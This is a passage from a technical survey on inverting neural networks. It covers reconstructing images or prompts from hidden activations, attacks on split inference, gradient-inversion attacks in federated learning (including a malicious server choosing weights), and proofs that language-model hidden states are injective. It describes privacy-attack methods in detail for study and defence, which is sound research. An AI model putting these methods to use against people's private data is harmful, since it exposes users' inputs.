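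The regularised inverse did almost the same as the other two, with 12.5% of samples passing at all layers within 0.01. This is unsurprising because the first two methods compute the same matrix in different ways, and a penalty of 0.0001 changes the result noticeably only for very small singular values. All three methods return nearly the same short solution from the many that fit, and none uses the fact that ReLU outputs can't be negative, so a better matrix inverse would not have helped.

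Anchuri and colleagues blame ReLU for much of the failure and write that the attack succeeded on sigmoid layers, but they give no figures. A sigmoid would remove only one obstacle, because the null spaces would remain and the pseudoinverse could still return hidden activations outside the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1. The first layer also has 64 outputs but only four inputs, so most sets of 64 activations don't correspond to any input.

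At a tolerance of 0.0001, which Anchuri and colleagues consider a reasonable allowance for rounding, every forgery failed. No false answer can pass every check exactly, because the client knows the query, and the query and the weights together determine every activation. A forgery can succeed only if its discrepancies are smaller than the tolerance or lie off the paths that the client checks. Someone trying to read a private input doesn't have to pass such checks and might accept a much looser match.

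### How hard can inversion be?

An exact method has to consider which ReLU neurons were active. A layer with *k* neurons has up to 2^*k* combinations of active and inactive neurons, and Nancy and colleagues solve a separate set of linear inequalities for each. The iris network has 96 hidden neurons, so there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. Most of them can't occur, because with four inputs the 64 neurons of the first layer can have at most 679,121 combinations. But this limit rises quickly with the number of inputs. Nancy and colleagues conclude that their method can't compute the full preimage of a large network, and suggest computing only part of it.

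No method is likely to be fast on every network. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four layers, or with two layers if every input is 1 or −1. An algorithm that was fast on every network could therefore be used to quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, give a simple construction that shows why. Let each input stand for a statement that is true (1) or false (−1). For the condition "A or B or not C", one neuron computes

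$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-a - b + c - 2)$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The second layer adds up such neurons for a whole list of conditions. An input that makes the network output 0 satisfies every condition, so finding one solves a logic puzzle for which the best known methods take exponential time. Duman Keles and Hegde show that, under a standard conjecture about these puzzles, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2^*n* settings of *n* inputs in the worst case. They also prove exponential lower bounds for finding an input that only approximately matches the output.

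An eavesdropper who has seen a real activation knows that some input produced it, and wants to know whether that input is the only one and how to find it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether all inputs that produce a given output lie close together is co-NP-complete. However, the proof depends on outputs that no input can produce, and the paper leaves open the case where the output is known to come from an input.

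*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) gives a stronger result for finding an input by showing that a ReLU network of moderate size can compute any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. If such functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, some networks are infeasible to invert even from outputs that came from real inputs.

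These results concern networks that could be built, which may not resemble the ones people train. Lei and colleagues proved that networks with random weights, by contrast, are easy to invert if each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. As with a single random layer, this holds for nearly any given input, though not for all inputs at once.

Lei and colleagues studied image generators, which expand a short code into a picture, whereas classifiers mostly get narrower towards the output, as the iris network does after its first layer. A single narrow layer can prevent recovery. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) found that, in image generators with random weights, a hidden layer that is too small makes inversion impossible for any algorithm.

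### Networks with a built-in inverse

Networks can also be designed so that working backwards is easy. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that can be inverted exactly up to its final averaging and scoring steps. Each block divides its activations into two halves, *a* and *b*, and outputs

$$(b,\; a + F(b))$$

where *F* is an ordinary stack of convolutions, normalisation and ReLU. To reverse the block, one computes *F*(*b*) again and subtracts it. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *F*(*b*) = ReLU(*b* − 2), the block outputs (3, 2). Since *F*(3) = 1, the missing half is 2 − 1 = 1. *F* doesn't need an inverse, because the reversal only runs it forwards.

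Ordinary image networks also lose information when they shrink their feature maps. i-RevNet instead moves the four pixels of each two-by-two square into four separate maps, which keeps every number.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the design on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A fully reversible version with 29 million weights misclassified 26.7% of photographs, compared with 24.7% for a conventional ResNet with 26 million weights. A wider version with 181 million weights matched the ResNet. When they inverted the fully reversible network on these photographs, the relative error was about three parts in a million, close to the limit set by rounding. A classifier therefore doesn't have to discard a photograph's details in its hidden layers to recognise what is in it.

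An exact inverse can still be very sensitive to errors. Jacobsen and colleagues approximated the network around a photograph by a matrix and computed its singular values. The largest 10,000 of about 150,000 singular values accounted for 97% of the sum of their squares. The network strongly shrinks changes in most other directions, so inversion would magnify any noise in them. Slight noise in the activations might therefore prevent an attacker from recovering a photograph that could be recovered from exact activations.

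In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) kept the usual residual blocks but rescaled their weights during training to keep the Lipschitz constant *L* of each block's added part below one. The resulting networks classified three standard sets of small images about as well as ordinary ones. Keeping *L* below one guarantees that the fixed-point iteration described earlier converges. After *n* rounds, the remaining error is at most *L*^*n*/(1 − *L*) times the size of the first correction, or about two millionths of that size for *L* = 0.5 and 20 rounds. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 rounds are usually enough in practice.

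The guarantee weakens with depth if the activations are noisy. With *L* = 0.5, inverting one block can at most double an error, so inverting 20 blocks could multiply it by up to about a million.

### Would a language model be harder to invert?

Anchuri and colleagues say their backward attack would be even less feasible against large language models, because these models use residual connections and complex activation functions such as SiLU. They didn't test this, as their attack on Llama-2-7B used gradient descent instead of matrix inverses.

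Neither reason is convincing. SiLU is similar to GELU, which discards less than ReLU, and skip connections can make a layer easier to invert. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies Behrmann and colleagues' method to attention, scaling it down until the layer is invertible. Ordinary language models train without this restriction, so the iteration may fail on them, but not because of the skip connection.

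Attention is a better reason to expect inversion to be difficult, because the last-token state after a layer depends on the layer's input states at every position in the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, each state has 4,096 entries, so for a 100-token prompt, an attacker who has only the last-token state has 4,096 equations for 409,600 unknowns. An attacker who has the states at every position has as many equations as unknowns, and can solve for the positions in order.

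The remark also applies only to working backwards from an output. An attacker with hidden states can instead search forwards over candidate tokens, without inverting any layer.

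## How are images reconstructed from the hidden layers of vision networks?

An attacker can't try every possible image as they could every token, but they can use another kind of forward search because pixels vary continuously. The attacker runs a trial image through the network, compares its activations with the observed ones, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. Finding that direction only requires computing how the activations change with the pixels, which white-box access makes possible.

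### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried this on a close copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Let Φ(*x*) be the activations of an image *x* at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ the observed activations. Apart from a constant that scales the pixels, they minimised

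$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j}x_{i,j}^6+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

The first term measures how badly the activations match. The second uses the sixth power of the pixel values, so it penalises large values heavily and keeps pixels in a normal range. The third is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs have a lower total variation than random noise, so this term favours images that look natural.

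The exponent β determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual change. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the image, while β = 2 removed them but blurred the edges.

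The method started from random noise and reconstructed 100 photographs from each layer. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the original images. Those from all the convolutional layers were recognisable, but they became fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers produced collections of parts. For example, a flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

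The activations of these images nevertheless closely matched those of the originals. At the last layer, the difference was 8.5% of the average distance between two photographs' activations, smaller than at any earlier layer. A weaker smoothness penalty reduced it to 5.3%, but the images then barely looked natural. As in Pattichis and colleagues' experiment, the method could match the activations closely without recovering the original image.

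In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) used the same approach, with a matching term and a total variation penalty, to attack split inference. They note that the penalty needs more weight when the device runs more layers, because the activations then determine less of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi had likewise increased its weight a hundredfold between the first layers and the last. He, Zhang and Lee reported accurate recovery, but on small images: handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

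### Training a decoder

The alternative is to train a second network, a decoder, that takes activations and outputs an image. The attacker collects many images *xᵢ*, computes their activations φ*ᵢ*, and adjusts the decoder *f* to minimise

$$\sum_i \|x_i - f(\varphi_i)\|^2$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox point out in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) that the best possible decoder returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is. If the activations fit a red car and a blue car equally well, the best output is a purple car. If the activations leave the position of an edge uncertain, the edge comes out blurred.

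Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer. Their results differ most from Mahendran and Vedaldi's in the deepest layers:

| Layer | Optimisation | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Early convolutional | Almost the original image | Close to the original |
| Late convolutional | Recognisable but fuzzy | Right colours and layout, less fine detail |
| First fully connected | Parts similar to those in the original | About twice the pixel error of the last convolutional layer |
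| Class scores | Fragments, with colours and positions lost | Blurred, with right colours and rough positions |

So the thousand class scores still contained the colours and rough layout, and the optimisation method had failed to recover them. In one test, Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green in one image and blue in another, and the decoder reproduced each colour from the scores alone. The five highest scores mattered less for the reconstruction than the other 995 combined.

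They also retrained AlexNet together with the decoder to preserve the image instead of classifying it. Reconstruction from the last convolutional layer then became almost perfect. Training for classification had therefore made the original network discard detail that the layer had room to keep.

After training, the decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for optimisation. It also doesn't require white-box access, only pairs of images and activations. He and colleagues collected such pairs by sending their own images through the system. For attackers who can't send images, they trained a substitute for the device's layers and inverted that.

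### Detail that comes from the prior

A decoder learns what photographs usually look like and uses this to fill in details that the activations don't specify. Dosovitskiy and Brox show this with HOG, an older, hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of edges in small cells. They computed it from black-and-white versions of photographs, so it contained no colour. The decoder still produced colour images, and it often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, though it left some people grey and sometimes produced a wrong colour.

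To find out where a detail in a reconstruction comes from, researchers can change it in the original image and repeat the attack. Changing the colour of an apple in the original also changed it in the reconstruction, so AlexNet's scores must have contained information about the colour. When Dosovitskiy and Brox made an image ten times brighter or darker before computing HOG, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder must have inferred the overall brightness from other features of the image.

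Later attacks use stronger priors, such as an image generator *G* trained on, for example, faces. The attacker searches for the input code *c* that minimises ‖Φ(*G*(*c*)) − Φ₀‖², rather than adjusting pixels directly. A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, can also serve as the prior if the attacker adjusts the image after each step to bring its activations closer to the observed ones.

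These priors replace the decoder's blur with sharp detail, but the detail may be wrong. If the activations determine the shape of a face but not the eyes, the generator supplies eyes that resemble those in its training photographs. An investigator looking at the result couldn't tell which features belong to the real person. Generators also have trouble producing images unlike their training data, so some attacks adjust the generator's intermediate activations as well as its input code.

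Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, whose feature maps shrink with depth. A standard vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and keeps one vector per patch at every layer. This may help explain why the best attack in Jin and colleagues' comparison recovered faces fairly well from Qwen3-VL's hidden states.

### Positions without values

Sending activations can take more bandwidth than sending the image, so some split-inference systems send only the largest ones. Some researchers have suggested that this also improves privacy, since less information leaves the device. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) tested this idea by separating the values of the transmitted activations from their positions, which are also transmitted.

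ResNet-18 is cut after the second of its four groups of layers. From a 64-by-64-pixel photograph, the device computes 128 feature maps of 8 by 8, or 8,192 activations, and keeps the largest 409, about 5%. In half precision, the full set takes up 16 kilobytes. The 409 values take up 818 bytes, and their positions take up less than 300 bytes more.

Hoefler and colleagues attacked the positions and the kept values separately. They tested the positions by replacing every kept value with 1, and the values by moving them to random positions. One attack used optimisation with a total-variation penalty, and the other used a decoder trained on similar images. For photographs of faces, they also used a face-recognition network to compare the decoder's output with one other photograph of each of 211 people. Guessing would rank the right person first 0.47% of the time.

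| What the server receives | SSIM, optimisation | SSIM, decoder | Right person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.516 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 0.436 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.076 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.154 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 0.143 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

With the decoder, the positions alone are almost as revealing as the positions and values together. The values alone are hardly better than nothing.

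Each feature map responds to a particular pattern, so an activation's position shows which pattern occurs and where in the image. A value without a position shows only that some pattern was strong somewhere. When Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the feature maps but kept the layout within each map, similarity on ordinary photographs fell from 0.428 to 0.136, no better than with random positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox had similarly found that setting all nonzero activations in AlexNet's first fully connected layer to the same number barely affected the reconstruction.

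The same people appeared in the training set and the test, so the decoder might have memorised them. Hoefler and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with people who were not in the training set. The right person still ranked first 20.8% of the time when the decoder was given only positions.

Sending even fewer activations lowered the similarity of the reconstructions only slowly. On ordinary photographs, keeping 2% of the positions, which took about 144 bytes per image, reduced it to 0.349. The faces in the study were only 48 pixels square, but on photographs of 160 by 160 pixels, the positions alone also gave nearly as good a reconstruction as the full message, with a similarity of 0.400 compared with 0.420.

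Optimisation failed to reconstruct images from the positions, even though this attacker knew the device's weights. The attack tried to raise the activations at the observed positions above all the others, but it scored lower with the true positions than with random ones. An engineer who tested the system only with this attack would wrongly conclude that the positions are harmless.

However, the decoder needs training data. Trained on 100 images, it reaches a similarity of 0.173 on ordinary photographs, compared with 0.414 when trained on 100,000. Hoefler and colleagues stress that 100 images are enough to beat optimisation, which scores 0.059, but 0.173 represents very little recovery, because a decoder that receives only random positions scores 0.142.

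### Getting activations from gradients

An attacker can sometimes compute activations without receiving them. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model on their own data and send a server only gradients, which measure how the loss (the model's error) changes with each weight. For a fully connected layer, an attacker can use these gradients to compute the layer's input.

Neuron *i* computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the loss *L* per unit change in $z_i$. A small change in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much, while a change in the bias changes $z_i$ by the same amount. Therefore

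$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=\delta_i$$

The weight gradient is the outer product $\delta x^\top$, so every row is a multiple of the input. Dividing row $i$ by the matching bias gradient, $\delta_i$, gives $x$ exactly, as long as $\delta_i$ isn't zero.

The ReLU layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) turns (1, 3) into (5, 0). If $\delta_1 = 0.5$, the first row's weight gradient is (0.5, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns (1, 3). The second neuron is inactive, so its gradients are zero. An attacker can recover the input from the gradients of one active neuron without knowing the weights, whereas the layer's output left a ray of possible inputs.

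Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, so this division gives hidden activations instead of the image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from these activations using the gradients of the convolutional layers. Once the attacker knows the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's pre-activations, that layer's weight gradient provides linear equations for its input. The attack doesn't require ReLU to have an inverse or the server to deviate from the training protocol.

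In *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, Chen and Liu (2025) derive a backward formula that works for networks in general and applies a pseudoinverse at each layer. They warn that it becomes numerically unstable for large arrays and offer a version that replaces each step with a small trained network. To train these networks, the attacker feeds known data to one client and records the gradients.

### How ARES turns the activations into images

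Clients usually compute gradients on a batch of images, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns a weighted average of the images' activations. For activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) with equal δ, the result is (2, 2). In ARES, an attack by Gong and colleagues, a malicious server separates the images by choosing the model's weights before sending it to clients.

The server gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron activates above a different threshold. Suppose two images produce weighted sums of 0.4 and 1.1. A neuron with threshold 0 activates for both, and a neuron with threshold 0.5 activates only for the second. The second neuron's gradients reveal the second image's activations, and subtracting them from the first neuron's gradients reveals the first image's activations. The method fails for images whose sums fall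 between the same two neighboring thresholds.

The server also fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and makes later ones pass their input through unchanged. The activations *h* then depend on the image through roughly one random layer and a ReLU, which Gong and colleagues approximate as multiplication by a constant μ. They write the image as *x* = Ψα, where Ψ is the set of wave patterns that JPEG compression also uses and α contains mostly zeros, and minimise

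$$\|\alpha\|_1+\|h-\mu W\Psi\alpha-\mu b\|_2$$

The first term, the sum of absolute values, favours sparse solutions. The second requires them to fit the activations.

On ImageNet photographs in batches of 32, ARES reached an average PSNR of 105 decibels, at which no error is visible. An earlier attack that separates images in the same way but doesn't invert the first layers reached 17 decibels. With batches of 256, where more images share an interval, the ARES average fell to 42 decibels. This average doesn't show how many of the reconstructions failed completely.

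Gong and colleagues compare ARES with a pseudoinverse in a single picture and report no error figures for the pseudoinverse, which gives a poor image. They attribute this to having fewer equations than unknowns. But their convolutional network has 12 first-layer filters for three colour channels, or four outputs per input value. If ReLU sets half of the outputs to zero, two equations remain for each unknown, and a pseudoinverse of the active rows alone should often work. The picture therefore can't show how much the sparse prior contributes on that network. The prior matters more in their fully connected network, where 512 neurons receive the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

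In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, ARES reached 92.3 decibels and a trained decoder called Scale-MIA reached 28.5, even though Scale-MIA's attacker had part of the training data. Solving equations can recover an image almost exactly if the activations determine it, but a trained decoder still makes small errors.

ARES's main advantage is being able to choose the network's weights, which someone who intercepts activations from an ordinary trained network cannot do. Gong and colleagues calculated that with random weights in every layer, their linear approximation already breaks down at two convolutional layers.

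## Can two prompts give a language model the same hidden state?

An attacker who reconstructs a prompt from a hidden state can be certain of it only if no other prompt produces the same state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved that different prompts almost always give a transformer different states, even when the attacker has only the last-token state. The result is surprising because normalisation discards a vector's length, GELU can give two pre-activations the same output, and attention averages many values into one.

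The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. The initial weights must come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a last-token state after the final layer is zero. The same is true after any earlier layer, because the layers up to that point form a smaller transformer.

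Nikolaou and colleagues credit a weaker result to Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a randomly initialised transformer gives two prompts different states at any position where they differ. This result still allows prompts that end the same way to share a last-token state.

### Why layers that lose information can still separate prompts

The row (2, 1) from the earlier examples isn't injective, since it turns (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 5) all into 5. But suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and every prompt has two tokens. The only possible prompts are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the row turns them into 0, 2, 1 and 3, so no two prompts share an output. The vector (0, 2) has the same output as (1, 0), but it isn't a prompt.

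Almost any other row would work too. With weights $(w_1, w_2)$, two of these prompts collide only if $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0$, $w_1 = w_2$ or $w_1 = -w_2$. Each condition is a line in the plane of possible weights. A line has no area (it has "measure zero"), so weights drawn at random from a Gaussian have zero probability of landing on one of the four.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary vectors but can be if their inputs are limited to language.

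### The proof

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for the prompt $s$. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, Nikolaou and colleagues study the squared distance

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The prompts collide exactly when $h(\theta) = 0$. Here the prompts stay fixed and the weights vary, as in the example with four lines.

A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series around every point. Sums, products and exponentials of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Softmax and LayerNorm with a positive ε are therefore analytic. GELU is also analytic, so $h$ is too. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, must be zero everywhere. ReLU doesn't have this property, because it is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive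 ones.

Any two prompts therefore have the same hidden state either for every choice of weights or only for a set of weights with measure zero. One choice of weights that gives them different hidden states is enough to rule out the first case.

If the prompts have different lengths or end in different tokens, it is easy to find weights that give them different hidden states. With all the weights in the layers set to zero, the residual connections pass the embeddings through unchanged. The hidden state at the last token is then that token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and these can be chosen so that the sums differ for the two prompts.

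If the prompts differ only before the last token, as "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor" do, attention has to carry the difference to the last position. Suppose one attention head at that position puts at least 90% of its weight on the fourth position, and its value is 1 for "dog", 0 for "cat", and 0 or 1 for every other token. The head then adds at least 0.9 to one entry of the last-token state for the "dog" sentence, and at most 0.1 for the "cat" sentence. Later layers with zero weights leave this difference unchanged.

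The published construction does not cover pairs such as "dog cat" and "cat cat", where the token that replaces "dog" is also the final token. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

So each pair of prompts collides only on a set of measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero. This proves the theorem for untrained models.

Training changes the weights, and it could in principle take them to values where two prompts give the same hidden state. For example, with the loss θ² and a step size of 0.5, one step of gradient descent takes every starting weight to exactly 0. If two prompts collided at 0, choosing the starting weight at random wouldn't prevent the collision. The proof therefore has to show that gradient descent on a language model doesn't map whole regions of weights into a set of measure zero.

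A gradient step with step size $\eta$ on the loss $L$ is the map $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. It can squeeze a region in this way only if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is zero on part of that region with positive volume. This determinant is also an analytic function of the weights, so again one choice of weights where it isn't zero is enough. When all the weights are zero, the determinant is

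$$\big(1 - \eta^2\|w\|^2\big)^d$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state, and $w$ is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the probabilities that the model should have predicted. The length of $w$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size below 1. A gradient step may stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't flatten one. The same reasoning applies to each further step and to training on batches of examples.

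Injectivity guarantees that an inverse exists, but not that anyone can compute it. As described earlier, some networks are infeasible to invert if one-way functions exist. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SipIt, uses the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last-token state alone to future work.

### Where real models differ from the theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found them all analytic. It doesn't follow that models with ReLU will not be injective, although a blog post about the paper, also called *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, draws that conclusion.

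ReLU can cause collisions. If a ReLU follows the two-weight row above, all four prompts give 0 whenever both weights are negative, which covers a quarter of the plane. In a transformer, however, the residual connection carries information around the ReLU. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, so the state is again an analytic function of the weights. The separating weights described above set the feed-forward networks to zero, so they work for every pattern. Since there are finitely many patterns, an untrained ReLU transformer with GPT-2's kind of position vectors is also injective with probability one.

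Positions cause a more serious problem. The proof assumes a separate trained vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral and many other models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Suppose such a model receives two prompts, one with a single token, A, and the other with A twice. Both positions of the second prompt start with the same vector. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) notes that their queries and keys are therefore the same before the rotation. The rotation can change how much attention each position receives, but the values are identical, so their weighted average is the same whatever the attention weights are. Every layer therefore computes the same state at both positions, and the two prompts share a last-token state whatever the model's weights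 are.

Llama models put a special start token before every prompt by default, which prevents this collision. The start token's value differs from A's, and its share of the average changes when A appears again. A full proof for these models would still need new separating weights.

The assumptions about training don't quite match practice either. Engineers usually start biases at exactly 0 and the normalisation scale γ at exactly 1, so the initial weights don't have a joint density. The separating weights can take these values, so the result for untrained models still holds, but the argument about gradient steps doesn't directly apply.

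Many language models train with Adam, which adjusts each step using running averages of earlier gradients. The result in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) covers Adam and other smooth methods, provided their steps don't flatten regions of weights. It doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

Of these differences, only the repeated token gives a reason to expect collisions. But the differences mean that the theorem alone can't rule out collisions in a particular trained model.

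### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions, where two different prompts give the same hidden state, in trained models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories families. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code on GitHub, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M, the smallest distance was 0.001, after the first layer of Llama.

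The paper's appendix defines a collision differently, as a pair of states whose entries all agree to within about one part in 100,000. For states with 4,096 entries of size 1, this definition would allow distances of up to about 0.0006, far more than the main threshold allows. No pair met this definition either.

A second test used the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's. Nikolaou and colleagues added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, compared the resulting states, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives only about 12.6 billion pairs for all ten prompts.

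The test is exhaustive only for the last token, where differences are easiest to detect because that token's embedding goes directly into the last-token state. The same blog post, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and treats the test as a sanity check.

Different hidden states can lead to the same answer, since the software picks one token from a long list of probabilities. Screenshots of ChatGPT giving the same answer to different prompts therefore don't disprove the theorem, although according to the post, thousands of people on X tried to use them that way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the probabilities, which should also differ between prompts under the same assumptions.

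Nikolaou and colleagues also tested prompts that lead to the same next token. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each one with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". This is a harder test than changing the last token, because all the differences lie earlier in the prompt. The smallest distance between two prompts' hidden states after the final layer was 3.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini.

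They then rounded the models' weights to 8 bits (INT8) or 4 bits (FP4), as engineers often do to save memory. The table gives the smallest distances after the final layer, including those for unrounded weights from both the main test and the rounding test.

| Model | Unrounded, main test | Unrounded, rounding test | INT8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
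| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The two unrounded columns appear to measure the same thing, yet Llama's value in one is twice its value in the other, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains why. Some of the closest pairs described in the appendix have distances of 1.274 for Llama and 1.146 for Mistral, close to the values from the rounding test. Different samples of prompts could explain the discrepancy, and so could a copying error, since 1.274 appears for both Mistral and Llama. Even the smallest value is 620,000 times the collision threshold, so the conclusion holds whichever column is right.

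Nikolaou and colleagues write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance. This is true for INT8 on all three models, but it is true for FP4 only on Phi-4-mini.

Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, while rounding the activations puts a direct limit on how many hidden states the model can have. Von Strauss tested activation rounding on Llama 3 and Qwen models. The sampled prompts still produced no collisions with 8-bit activations, but they produced a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

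### How close two states can get

The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by any minimum distance. In the two-token example, the weights (1, 1.0000001) separate all four prompts, but the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by only one ten-millionth. That difference is useless to an attacker whose copy of the state contains more noise.

Repeated tokens show how such small differences arise. Suppose an attention head averages evenly over a start token with value 0 and *n* copies of a token with value 1. The result is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one copy and 2/3 for two. Every *n* gives a different result, so in exact arithmetic the average determines the number of copies. For 20 and 21 copies, the results are about 0.9524 and 0.9545. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.004, so both round to 0.953125.

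Other heads may preserve a difference that one head's average loses, but *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the whole last-token state can lose it too. The paper compares a prompt with a copy whose last token is repeated. As the prompts get longer, their last-token states become arbitrarily close, until the difference is too small for the number format to represent. The proof assumes that information about position fades to zero with distance, which may not be true of a trained model.

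Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones followed by a single zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". One would expect this if the states for different strings had become nearly identical, but it isn't proof, because a model can also give the same wrong answer from clearly different states. A hint to check carefully improved the answers considerably.

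The closest pairs Nikolaou and colleagues found in ordinary text resembled these artificial ones. Most were pieces of Python code that differed only by extra line breaks at the end. Mistaking one prompt in such a pair for the other would hardly matter to an attacker.

*TIDE* (2026) reports that some tokens have poorly trained embeddings because they seldom appear in training. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, sentences that differed only in one such token had hidden states that stayed close together until the last few layers. Names and passwords often contain unusual tokens, so an attacker working from noisy hidden states might recover the rest of a sentence but get its most sensitive word wrong.

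The evidence on ordinary long prompts is mixed. In tests of up to about 500 tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between GPT-2 states grew with length for short prompts and then levelled off. They concluded that collisions are unlikely at any length. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, and found that the lowest ratios shrank as prompts got longer. The two findings are compatible because longer prompts usually differ at more positions, so the ratio can fall even if the distance stays the same.

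### More prompts than states

Some prompts must share a hidden state once prompts are long enough, because there are then more possible prompts than possible states. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes, people usually run transformers with 16- or 32-bit numbers. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states.

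The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and specifying one of them takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. Prompts of *n* tokens therefore outnumber the possible states when

$$16.97\,n > 65{,}536$$

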